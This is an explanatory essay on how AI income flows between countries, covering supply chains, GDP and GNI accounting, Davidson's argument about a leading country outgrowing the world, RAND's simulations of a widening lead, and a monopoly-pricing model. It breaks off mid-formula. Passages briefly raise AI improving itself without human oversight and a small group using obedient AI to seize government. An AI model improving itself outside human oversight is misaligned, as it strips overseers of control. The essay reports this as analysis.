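# Could the United States Capture Most of the World's Gains from AI?

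## How gains from AI move between countries

American companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and their main rivals are Chinese companies. Economists and foreign-policy analysts have therefore begun to ask whether the United States could take most of the income that AI adds to the world economy, and whether it could use other countries' dependence on AI to influence those countries' domestic and foreign policies. Much of the disagreement is about who pays whom for AI, where the recipients are, who owns them, and which government taxes them.

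### The supply chain at the end of 2026

An AI service reaches its user through several layers of suppliers, and the user deals with the model developer. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the American companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. Chinese developers such as MiniMax offer open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run them.

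The models run in data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon's share of world spending on cloud infrastructure at 26 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's at 19 percent, Google's at 16 percent, and that of Alibaba, the largest Chinese provider, at 4 percent. Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, though its data do not cover every owner. Most of the hardware is also in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the American share of advanced AI computing at about three-quarters in 2025, China's at 14 percent and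 the European Union's below 5 percent.

The American position is weaker further up the supply chain. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Their memory comes from two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron. ASML in the Netherlands, with contributions from Zeiss in Germany, builds the machines that print the chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* notes that Nvidia also relies heavily on China for inputs such as critical minerals. Several of these steps are chokepoints, controlled by so few suppliers that they can block everyone else. The United States leads this chain but doesn't own all of it, so some of the money goes to other countries whatever the US government does.

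### One task, 100 euros

Suppose a German machine-tool maker uses an American model to prepare quotations for its customers. The work used to take 100 euros' worth of staff time, and now the firm pays 30 euros for AI instead. (These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example, but a few of the proportions follow real company accounts.) The firm is 70 euros better off. The other 30 euros go to the model developer, which passes much of the money on:

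| Who ends up with the 30 euros | Euros |
|---|---|
| Model developer, for staff and other costs | 10 |
| Model developer, as profit before tax | 3 |
| Data-centre owner, for electricity, buildings and staff | 5 |
| Data-centre owner, as profit before tax | 4 |
| Chip designer, for staff and other costs | 1 |
| Chip designer, as profit before tax | 5 |
| Chip factories and memory makers in Asia | 2 |

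In this example, the developer pays the data centre 17 of its 30 euros. The proportion is about the same at Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to the investor-research site Sacra. That spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so it overstates what one task costs to run. The developer's profit of 3 euros is 10 percent of its revenue, close to the 11 percent adjusted operating margin that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites for the same quarter. The chip designer takes in 8 euros and pays 2 to its manufacturers, keeping three-quarters. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a similar share for Nvidia, whose gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 percent.

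Economic surplus is the value a good creates beyond what it costs to provide. The task is worth 100 euros to the German firm and costs 18 to provide, if the whole payment to Asia counts as cost (some of it is also profit). That leaves a surplus of 82 euros, of which the buyer gets 70 and the suppliers get 12. Perhaps 4 of those 12 euros are the ordinary return that the suppliers' investors require. The remaining 8 are rent, which is income above what a supplier needs to stay in business. A firm can usually earn rent only because it has few rivals.

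Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that the rent from AI goes to the layers of the supply chain on either side of the model developers. A customer can switch models by changing a setting, but nobody can quickly replace Nvidia or TSMC. Profits so far fit their argument. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia had net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, a far higher margin than Anthropic's. However, these figures come from a building boom. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, compares the roughly $30 billion that customers paid for generative AI in early 2026 with a chip build-out of about $100 billion, so investors were paying for much of the hardware in advance.

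Anthropic and Nvidia are both American, so which of them earns the economic rent from AI matters a great deal to investors but less to how the gains are divided between countries. Because some of that rent can go to chipmakers, American income from AI depends only partly on having the best model. For example, a German firm that runs a free Chinese model on rented Nvidia chips still sends money to Nvidia in California.

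The buyer's 70-euro saving also depends on what it can combine with the model. A machine-tool maker gets nothing of value from the model without price lists, engineering drawings, a factory to fill the orders and people who know which quotations are sensible. Economists call these complementary inputs. A firm that lacks them may save 20 euros on the same task, or nothing. A firm's owner, workers or landlord may each claim part of any saving. If every machine-tool maker adopts the same model, competition will probably lead them to cut their prices, and part of the 70 euros will go to their customers, some of whom are abroad.

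### What the national accounts record

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what people and firms produce inside a country, whoever owns the firms. *Definition and calculation of gross national income at market prices* (2003), a piece of European Union law, gives one way to add it up:

GDP = final uses of goods and services + exports − imports

The 30 euros are an import of services, so they count against German GDP. Whether GDP rises or falls overall depends on what happens to the staff whose time the firm saved. If they move to other work worth 100 euros, German output rises by 100, imports rise by 30, and GDP rises by 70. If they find no other work, the firm makes the same machines as before but imports 30 euros more, and GDP falls by 30. The firm's profit rises by 70 in both cases, but in the second, wages fall by 100.

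Germany loses less than the 30 euros by buying AI abroad, even though a German supplier would have kept the full amount in German GDP. The engineers and electricity that a domestic supplier would have needed now do other work in the German economy, so the country mostly forgoes the profit, and above all the rent. It loses little when it imports something at close to cost, so much of the argument about AI and national income depends on how far prices exceed costs.

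If the data centre moves to Frankfurt but keeps its American owner, the German firm still pays 30 euros to the developer in California. The developer now pays 17 of them to the data centre in Germany for computing, and the centre spends 8 of those on imported chips. (For simplicity, this counts the chips as used up at once, though they last for several years.) German GDP is 9 euros higher than with the data centre in America. Of those 9 euros, 5 pay for electricity, buildings and staff, and the other 4 are the owner's profit. If Germany taxes profits at 25%, its treasury gets 1 euro and the American owner gets 3.

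Those last 3 euros count in German GDP but not in German income. Gross national income (GNI) is the sum of the incomes of a country's residents, and Eurostat's *Gross national income (GNI)* (2023) sets out the link between the two measures, which comes to this:

GNI = GDP + income received from abroad − income paid abroad

"Income" here means wages, interest, profits and the like, not payments for goods and services, which are already accounted for in GDP. So the Frankfurt data centre adds 9 euros to Germany's GDP and 6 to its GNI. This would be true even if the profit stayed in Germany. The OECD's *Gross national income* explains that cross-border income includes the retained earnings of foreign-owned enterprises as well as the dividends they pay out. A government that attracts foreign data centres can therefore report good GDP figures while a fair part of the proceeds belongs to the foreign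 owners.

### Four routes for wealth

Prices are the most direct route. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, treat AI as an input that a country imports, like oil. In their benchmark model, where the country's other goods trade at fixed world prices, a small change in the price of AI changes national income as follows:

dY/dp = −M

When the price of imported AI rises, a country loses roughly the price increase multiplied by the quantity it imports. If German firms buy a billion AI tasks a year from abroad and the price per task goes from 30 to 31 euros, Germany loses about a billion euros a year, or slightly less as some firms cut back. A country can also lose when the prices of its exports fall. AI that replaces labour may lower the world price of goods that the country has exported because its workers made them well.

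The maximum price of AI depends on the frontier premium, the gap between the best AI systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Suppose the best model would save the German firm 100 euros on a task, while an open-weight model would save it 70 and cost 5 to run. The firm can gain 65 euros by using the open model, so it will pay at most 35 for the best one. If the open model would save only 20 euros, the firm would pay up to 85. Competition among frontier developers may keep the actual price well below these limits. In the first half of 2026, Garicano and Saa-Requejo found a widely used Chinese model selling at $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's leading models, which some customers clearly thought was worth the higher price.

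Ownership moves money through profits and share prices, and this money can flow in the opposite direction to the fees. The three suppliers in the example make 12 euros in profit. After a 25 percent tax, 9 euros are left for shareholders, and if a German pension fund owns a tenth of the shares, 90 cents belong to Germans. If the gain comes as a higher share price rather than a dividend, German savers are richer but GNI does not show it. Owning shares does not give a buyer influence, however. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its stock-market listing, the founders' special class of stock has no right to profits but carries 50.1 percent of the votes in most matters, which leaves ordinary shareholders in the minority. A foreign government could buy ordinary shares to hedge against American gains, but it would not gain a say over who may use the model.

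Tax revenue depends on where profits and wages arise. The United States would collect 3 euros on the 12 euros of profit in the example if all of it arose there. Germany's revenue again depends on whether the staff find other work. If the German state takes 40 percent of wages in tax and social contributions and 30 percent of profits, it used to collect 40 euros on the 100 euros of wages. If the staff find no other work, it instead collects 21 euros on the firm's extra 70 euros of profit, a loss of 19 euros, and it may owe unemployment benefit as well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worry that if AI shifts income from workers to companies, countries that host none of the companies may lose tax revenue and gain no new source of it. They suggest that these countries could keep some revenue through data centres, local subsidiaries or negotiated revenue sharing. Data centres alone would probably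 replace little of it, since the Frankfurt data centre in the example brings in only 1 euro of tax.

The fourth route is concessions made under pressure, and the resulting gains may never be recorded as payments for AI. A supplier can obtain concessions by threatening to withhold something a country badly needs. Segal notes that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A government could do the same with its own companies' products, and the American restrictions of June 2026 made that less hypothetical. The country under pressure might drop a tax on American firms or promise to buy something unrelated. This route also interferes with the other three, because a state that fears a cut-off will be slower to tax the supplier or cap its prices.

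### A larger share or an absolute loss

People who say that America will "take the gains" from AI can mean that it will get most of the new income, or that it will also leave other countries poorer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world's income is 100, of which the United States has 25 and everyone else has 75. If AI raises the total to 160, with 70 for the United States and 90 for the rest, the American share rises from 25 percent to about 44 percent, and the rest of the world is 20 percent richer than before. If the total reaches only 140 and the United States still gets 70, the rest of the world also gets 70, which is less than the 75 it had before.

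The first case doesn't require anyone to lose income to America. The second requires something that makes other countries poorer than they were without AI, such as idle workers, lower export prices or forced concessions. Athey and Scott Morton show that a country's total welfare can fall when it imports AI from a supplier with market power, so the second case is possible, but a high price alone is not enough to cause it. A German firm that pays 30 euros for AI that saves it 100 has gained, and Germany has gained too if the firm's former staff find equally good work.

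Germany can also lose in a weaker sense. If competition would have brought the fee down to 20 euros, Germany is 10 euros worse off per task than it might have been, though still better off than before. Complaints about American rents are often about this forgone gain, though they can sound like claims that Germany has become poorer. The distinction matters less for political power, because a country whose income has risen by a fifth may still lose influence relative to a United States whose income has nearly tripled.

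## The view that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. For that share to pass one half, its economy would have to grow much faster than everyone else's for many years. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson argues that the country leading in AI might manage this without threatening anyone. In his argument, the leader doesn't need to charge other countries high prices, because its larger economy grows faster, which makes it larger still. Davidson calls the piece speculative and treats China as another possible leader.

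### Growth that speeds up

In recent history most economies have grown roughly exponentially, by about the same percentage each year. If two countries both grow by 3 percent a year, their relative sizes stay the same. Economies of size 75 and 25 would double to 150 and 50 in about 23 years, and the smaller one would still have a quarter of the total.

Davidson thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do the mental and physical work that people do, could end this pattern. Today a country can use its output to make more machines but not more people, and extra machines add little without people to run them. With AGI, it could use its output to make more workers too. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, which alone gives fast but steady growth. Growth accelerates if the extra workers also improve technology, because each round of investment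 then yields more than the last.

Davidson draws his charts with this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is the number of years, and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 25 and 75, and k is 0.0004 a year. At first they grow at 1 percent and 3 percent a year. After 25 years the smaller one's output is 25 / (1 − 0.25), or about 33, and the larger one's is 75 / (1 − 0.75), or 300. The smaller economy's share of total output has fallen from 25 percent to 10 percent, though its own output is a third higher than at the start. Five years later its share is below 5 percent. Soon after year 33 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before shortages of energy,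 land or materials slow growth down.

The same point is easier to see when the lead is measured in years. Davidson imagines two countries on the same accelerating growth path, with the leader's economy 50 percent larger. At 3 percent growth, the leader is 14 years ahead, and it keeps that 14-year lead as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large. A modest lead therefore becomes near-total dominance only if growth becomes extremely fast. Davidson says economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, but he finds it plausible that they could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

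### The leader needs more than half

The economies of 25 and 75 in the example roughly match the relative sizes of the United States and the rest of the world. If all the other countries trade with each other but not with the United States, the United States is the smaller economy and falls behind. Davidson accepts this. Countries that trade extensively grow more as a single economy would, so he concludes that a country or trading bloc must have more than half of world output before it can leave the rest behind.

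Davidson thinks AI could plausibly lift the United States past that line. His precedent is Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. He applies this eightfold rise to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because multiplying the American share of 25 percent by eight would give 200 percent. The ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States 73 percent of world output, or "about 70%" as he puts it. The same method raises China's share from a fifth to two-thirds.

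The arithmetic is correct, but Britain's rise is a weak precedent. It took 400 years, many of them before the industrial revolution, and required growth only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world's. To repeat it in 20 years, the United States would have to grow about 11 percent a year faster than everyone else. Reaching half of world output is easier, since US output only has to go from a third of the rest of the world's to equal to it, but doing that in 20 years still takes a lead of nearly 6 percent a year. China kept up roughly that lead for three decades, but by catching up with richer countries. Britain's share also stopped at 8 percent, far below the level at which Davidson's argument begins to apply.

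A bloc of allied countries could start with a larger share of world output than the United States alone. Davidson adds up the shares of the United States (25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5), which come to 50.5 percent. If Australia alone left, the bloc would drop below half. This version of the argument is also less relevant to whether America captures the gains, because America's allies produce about half of the bloc's output.

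Even a country with more than half of world output depends on imports. The United States can't make advanced chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and would need years to replace them. Davidson replies that the leader could withstand a break in trade. If the break cut everyone's output to a third, a United States with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The loss might also be short-lived, because an economy that doubles every year or faster soon makes up lost ground, and the leader may accept a few weeks of slower growth in exchange for lasting dominance. It might not have to stop trading at all, because it would do well enough without a deal to demand terms of trade that preserved its lead. It could also separate its economy gradually.

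The argument depends heavily on the assumption that both sides lose the same share of their output. Suppose the United States has 60 percent of world output and the rest of the world has 40. If each side loses two-thirds of its output, the United States is left with 20 percent of the original world total and the rest of the world with about 13. If the rest of the world loses only a third, because it kept the chip factories, it is left with about 27, and the United States is the smaller economy again.

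### Copying

Davidson finds technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to other firms and countries, the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods. AI has also spread this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Davidson thinks even OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to produce an answer. Competitors can also train models on the outputs of a model they have paid to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

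Much of what improves a model is public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Any company with the hardware could have had both improvements. Labs also give away information for reasons other than money. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as acknowledging that the company's newly released training data let competitors see more clearly where it stands. Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify the release.

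To outgrow the world, the leader would have to stop most of this, even though its own companies profit from selling abroad. When an American firm sells a robot to a German one, both gain. Other German firms then learn how to build such robots, which reduces America's future share of world output, but neither party to the sale bears that loss. The US government would therefore have to forbid many profitable sales, making the country poorer for a time in order to raise its share of world output. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and he thinks that shutting out other democracies would offend many Americans. He considers two exceptions more likely. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI to run the government and economy, or the United States and its allies, including countries such as Germany and Japan, might extend their existing chip controls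 to outgrow authoritarian states.

How well other countries can keep up by copying depends on what AI they have. Suppose American AI makes a century of ordinary technical progress in a year, while foreign engineers without AI need a year to take apart and reproduce a new machine. By the time they succeed, the machine is a century out of date. If the foreign engineers have AI nearly as good, copying speeds up too, and it remains easier than inventing because the copier starts from something that works. The lag between the best models and their rivals therefore matters more as progress speeds up. Davidson expects a lot of diffusion by default, partly because American AI would make the most money if it were used with factories and workers in other countries.

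A single company would have fewer coordination problems, and Davidson considers whether one could outgrow the world by itself. He puts the rest of the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of factories and robots that copied themselves every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He initially expected slower growth, with physical capital taking about a year to double once AGI arrived. He later revised that view, reasoning that the company would have far better AI by the time the race was decided, but he still thinks a single company is unlikely to outgrow the world.

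### Precedent and outer space

People might refuse to join a bloc that could outgrow everyone else if they foresee that some of its members could later leave them behind in the same way. In Davidson's illustration, 51 people out of 100 form a trading bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson replies that people might take the risk anyway, that AI might help them make binding promises, that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and that a single country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away. He finds the last two replies the most persuasive. They seem reasonable, though the one about government applies only if a single country outgrows the rest.

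Davidson also considers resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 60 percent of world output might take only 60 percent of the resources in space, which would leave its share unchanged. It would take more if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, but Davidson leaves open whether it could. His stronger argument is that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming most of the solar system's energy. Otherwise, its growth would eventually slow as it approached the limits of technology, and others would catch up. None of this bears on AI income over the next few years.

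### RAND's model of a widening lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives a more formal treatment. It examines when a temporary lead in AGI fades and when it reinforces itself. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer catch up. He says this is not a claim about coercion.

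His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in three things: the quality of their AI technology (Δx), how widely they use it (Δz), and the hardware available to run it (Δh). All the gaps are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

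change in Δx = λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = λz·Δz + ρ·Δx − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

change in Δh = λh·Δh + μ·Δy

The last line contains the income gap, Δy, which depends on technology, use and a further gap in ordinary capital (Δκ):

Δy = 0.3·Δκ + 0.7·(Δx + Δz)

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the gap in use | −0.36 to −0.09 |
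| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means a gap tends to close. At −0.14, for instance, it halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. A positive λx means the technology gap widens by itself, because better AI helps the leader build even better AI. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

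Two other loops can widen the lead even if λx is negative. In the development flywheel, wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. In the hardware loop, the leader spends its higher income on chips and data centres, so it can use more AI and learn more from it, which raises its income again. A shortage of hardware therefore slows the leader at first but can later shut the follower out.

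Which loop matters depends on whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity. That gives four cases. The gaps close over time under these conditions:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds fast** | λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ | λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ |
| **Investment responds slowly** | The same conditions, but income gaps open more slowly | λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ, with further conditions on capital |

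In the top left case, suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04, and the leader starts with twice the follower's income, split evenly between better technology and wider use. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, so the forces closing the gap are stronger, and after 20 years the leader is only about 10 percent richer than the follower. If β and ρ are both 0.3, their product is 0.09, and after 20 years the leader is about 168 times as rich as the follower. The results are very sensitive to such values, and Sytsma says that past experience does not establish what β or ρ should be.

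### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded quickly or slowly. He counts a run as a "DEA-100" if the leader has a decisive economic advantage and reaches 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio.

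The leading country outgrew the rest of the world in about half of the runs. The share ranged from 39 percent with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62 percent with a two-year head start and fast investment. In 20 to 24 percent of runs, the gap closed. The remaining runs formally counted as divergent, but the divergence was often modest, with the leader on average about 30 percent richer after 20 years. A longer head start mostly increased the winner's lead and hardly changed how often the gap closed.

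These numbers depend mostly on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma draws it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the runs assume an intelligence explosion (a positive λx), which in this model guarantees that the gap widens. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion, 80 came from the hardware loop, and 2 from the development flywheel. The gap reached a hundredfold in nearly four-fifths of the runs with an intelligence explosion and about 5 percent of those without. The 5 percent figure is the relevant one for readers who doubt that a lead in AI technology will widen itself.

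The upper limit of 0.50 comes from this formula:

λx ≈ θ·s·(m − 1)·1.4

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth in the logarithm of AI software efficiency. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast (m = 4), that half of this progress matters for the wider economy (s = 0.5), and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lead after rivals have copied the rest (θ = 0.25). The result is 0.53. Sytsma takes the speed-up from work that Davidson co-wrote, so the RAND model is not independent support for Davidson's view. The formula also gives the amount by which the technology gap grows each year, but Sytsma uses the result as λx, which multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the model's gap grows faster than the estimate justifies.

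Sytsma also tests what a follower could do once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and construction of data centres. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, purchasing rules and vendor restrictions to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. This is how often each one kept the gap below a hundredfold in year 20, among runs that would otherwise have reached it:

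| Policy and type of run | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, intelligence explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial, no intelligence explosion | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment, intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment, no intelligence explosion | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Some of these successes may only be delays past year 20. When strong denial failed against an intelligence explosion, it delayed the outcome by 1.3 years on average. Acting sooner helps, and strong denial prevents about a quarter of those outcomes if the follower starts early. In his online summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma concludes that weak early action beats strong late action, but that seems too general. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and far better than weak denial. The follower would also have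 more time in that case. The median run took about 14.5 years to reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though the fastest runs took three years.

If the United States is the leader, few followers could carry out full-stack denial, because a follower would have to control something the leader needs. Outside China, the obvious candidates are the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

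### Assumptions that favour the leader

Sytsma's main model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits the gains from adding AI. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that feedback through wider use is weaker while human work still matters. If people and AI contribute equally, for example, 10 percent more AI adds only about 5 percent to effective labour. Sytsma writes that this weakening disappears once AI dominates, but that is true only if people and AI remain fairly good substitutes. If some work can only be done by people, the benefit of extra AI shrinks towards zero as AI becomes plentiful. If people must do a tenth of the work in fixed proportion to the rest, even free and unlimited AI can raise output at most tenfold, and any further growth depends on people.

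Bottlenecks of this kind are one reason to doubt that growth will accelerate much, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to cause a significant acceleration. If they are right, his main argument fails at the first step. The country with the best AI could still have a larger economy for a while, because other countries would take time to adopt the technology, but its size alone would no longer make it grow faster. Sytsma's earlier paper, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), contrasts a world of AI agents that work alone and copy themselves with one in which AI consists of narrow tools that help people do their jobs. The simulations of decisive advantage don't include the second world.

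Trade is the other large omission. In Sytsma's model, the two blocs don't buy AI from each other, there are no third countries, and markets are competitive, so nobody earns more than a competitive return. A follower that could rent the leader's AI would use AI more widely than the model allows and keep some of the resulting income. The leader would also collect fees, which could finance more hardware. The net effect could go either way, and the model can't be used to determine which. Davidson gives trade much more attention, but his equation assumes that every country gets the new technology at the same time and that countries differ only in size. It therefore leaves out the American lead in AI, which he accounts for through the comparison with Britain.

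### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Since so much depends on λx, evidence that AI is accelerating its own development matters more than most of the other numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on computer code they hadn't seen, measured after pretraining, the first stage of training. A lower loss means the model predicts the code better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast.

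That is what one might expect to see if AI had begun to do much of the research, but there are more ordinary explanations. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research all at once, with much more computing power. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is what happened. It fits the timing well. If it is right, the rapid improvement will end when the backlog of research runs out, so another year of data should help to distinguish it from research done by AI.

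Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. On that index, Epoch AI found a steady gain of 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A faster but steady gain looks more like the result of a one-time improvement in method than of research that keeps accelerating. Epoch AI also looked for acceleration on four measures of progress and found none on one of them, a test in which models have only five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools.

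Evidence from inside the companies is more direct. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes* (2026), argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers get done. If software progress as a whole had doubled in speed, Sytsma's formula would put λx at about 0.18, far below his upper limit. However, researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for experiments that need scarce chips, so overall progress has probably sped up by less. The companies take the possibility of a larger speedup seriously enough to discuss limits. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve in December and wrote that AI must not improve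 itself without human oversight.

Faster research doesn't widen a lead if rivals speed up too. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. OpenAI pulled ahead for a while, and then Anthropic caught up, whereas a positive λx would have made OpenAI's lead grow. Both companies are American, so this is weak evidence about China.

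## The view that countries buying AI lose income to the seller

Another worry, different from Davidson's, is that a few foreign companies could charge so much for AI that most of its benefit goes abroad. Athey and Scott Morton ask when this would leave the buying country poorer than it would be without AI.

### A high price alone causes no absolute loss

Their benchmark result (dY/dp = −M, where M is the quantity imported) describes a small change in price. Adding up such changes, from the current price to one so high that nobody buys, gives the whole benefit of having AI:

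income with AI at price p − income without AI = the sum of M over all prices above p

Imports are never negative, so the sum can't be negative either. Suppose Germany would buy 10 billion AI tasks a year at 30 euros each, and its demand falls in a straight line to zero as the price rises to 100 euros. At 30 euros, AI adds 350 billion euros a year to German income. At 80 euros, Germany buys fewer than 3 billion tasks a year and gains about 29 billion euros. It loses more than nine-tenths of the gain it would have had at 30 euros, but is still better off than without AI.

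This result holds only if the country can sell its other goods abroad at unchanged prices, so that workers who lose their jobs to AI can produce something the world will buy. Athey and Scott Morton drop that assumption in their main model.

### How voluntary purchases can make a country poorer

The main model has two sectors that sell only at home. The first, such as business services, can use AI and contains many firms with slightly different products. The second, such as care, can't use AI and employs everyone the first doesn't need. Without AI, firms in the first sector employ both skilled and unskilled workers. A firm that adopts AI keeps its skilled workers but no longer needs unskilled ones.

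The adopter pays a foreign supplier a usage fee that rises with the firm's output, like a price per token, and a fixed access fee, like a subscription. Each firm also pays a fixed licence fee at home, which the government divides among households. New firms enter until the last one just breaks even.

A firm adopts AI if the fees are lower than the wages it saves. The unskilled workers it lets go move into care, where each extra worker adds less than the one before, so unskilled wages fall across the country. One small firm hardly affects wages, so it has no reason to take this fall into account. It also has no reason to care whether it spends 50 euros on wages or on AI fees, although only the wages are part of national income. The access fee also raises the cost of being in business, so fewer firms survive, customers have less choice and the government collects fewer licence fees.

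### A worked example

A numerical example of the model has to fill a gap in the published equations. Households are the only customers of both sectors, and their total spending equals the country's own income, which leaves nothing to pay the foreign supplier. The example below assumes that the supplier spends its fees on the country's care services, as foreign patients might.

The country has 50 skilled and 50 unskilled workers, who each earn 1 before AI arrives. Households spend half their income on business services. Producing one unit of these services takes half a skilled worker and half an unskilled worker, so it costs 1, and firms charge twice their unit costs. National income before AI is 133, of which 100 is wages and 33 is licence fees. AI can do the unskilled half of the work, and running it costs the supplier nothing.

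A monopolist earns the most by charging a usage fee of about 0.30 and an access fee of about 11 percent of the domestic licence fee. The first firm to adopt AI replaces 0.50 of wages with 0.30 of fees, which cuts its unit cost from 1 to 0.80. Once every firm has adopted it, the unskilled wage is 0.80 and the skilled wage is 1.25. Unit costs are then 0.92 with AI and would be 1.02 for a firm that went back to unskilled workers. The difference just covers the access fee, so no firm gains by giving up AI. However, no firm earns more than it did before AI existed.

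Athey and Scott Morton measure the effect on the country with this formula:

W₁/W₀ = (m₀/m₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)^(1 + α/(σ − 1))

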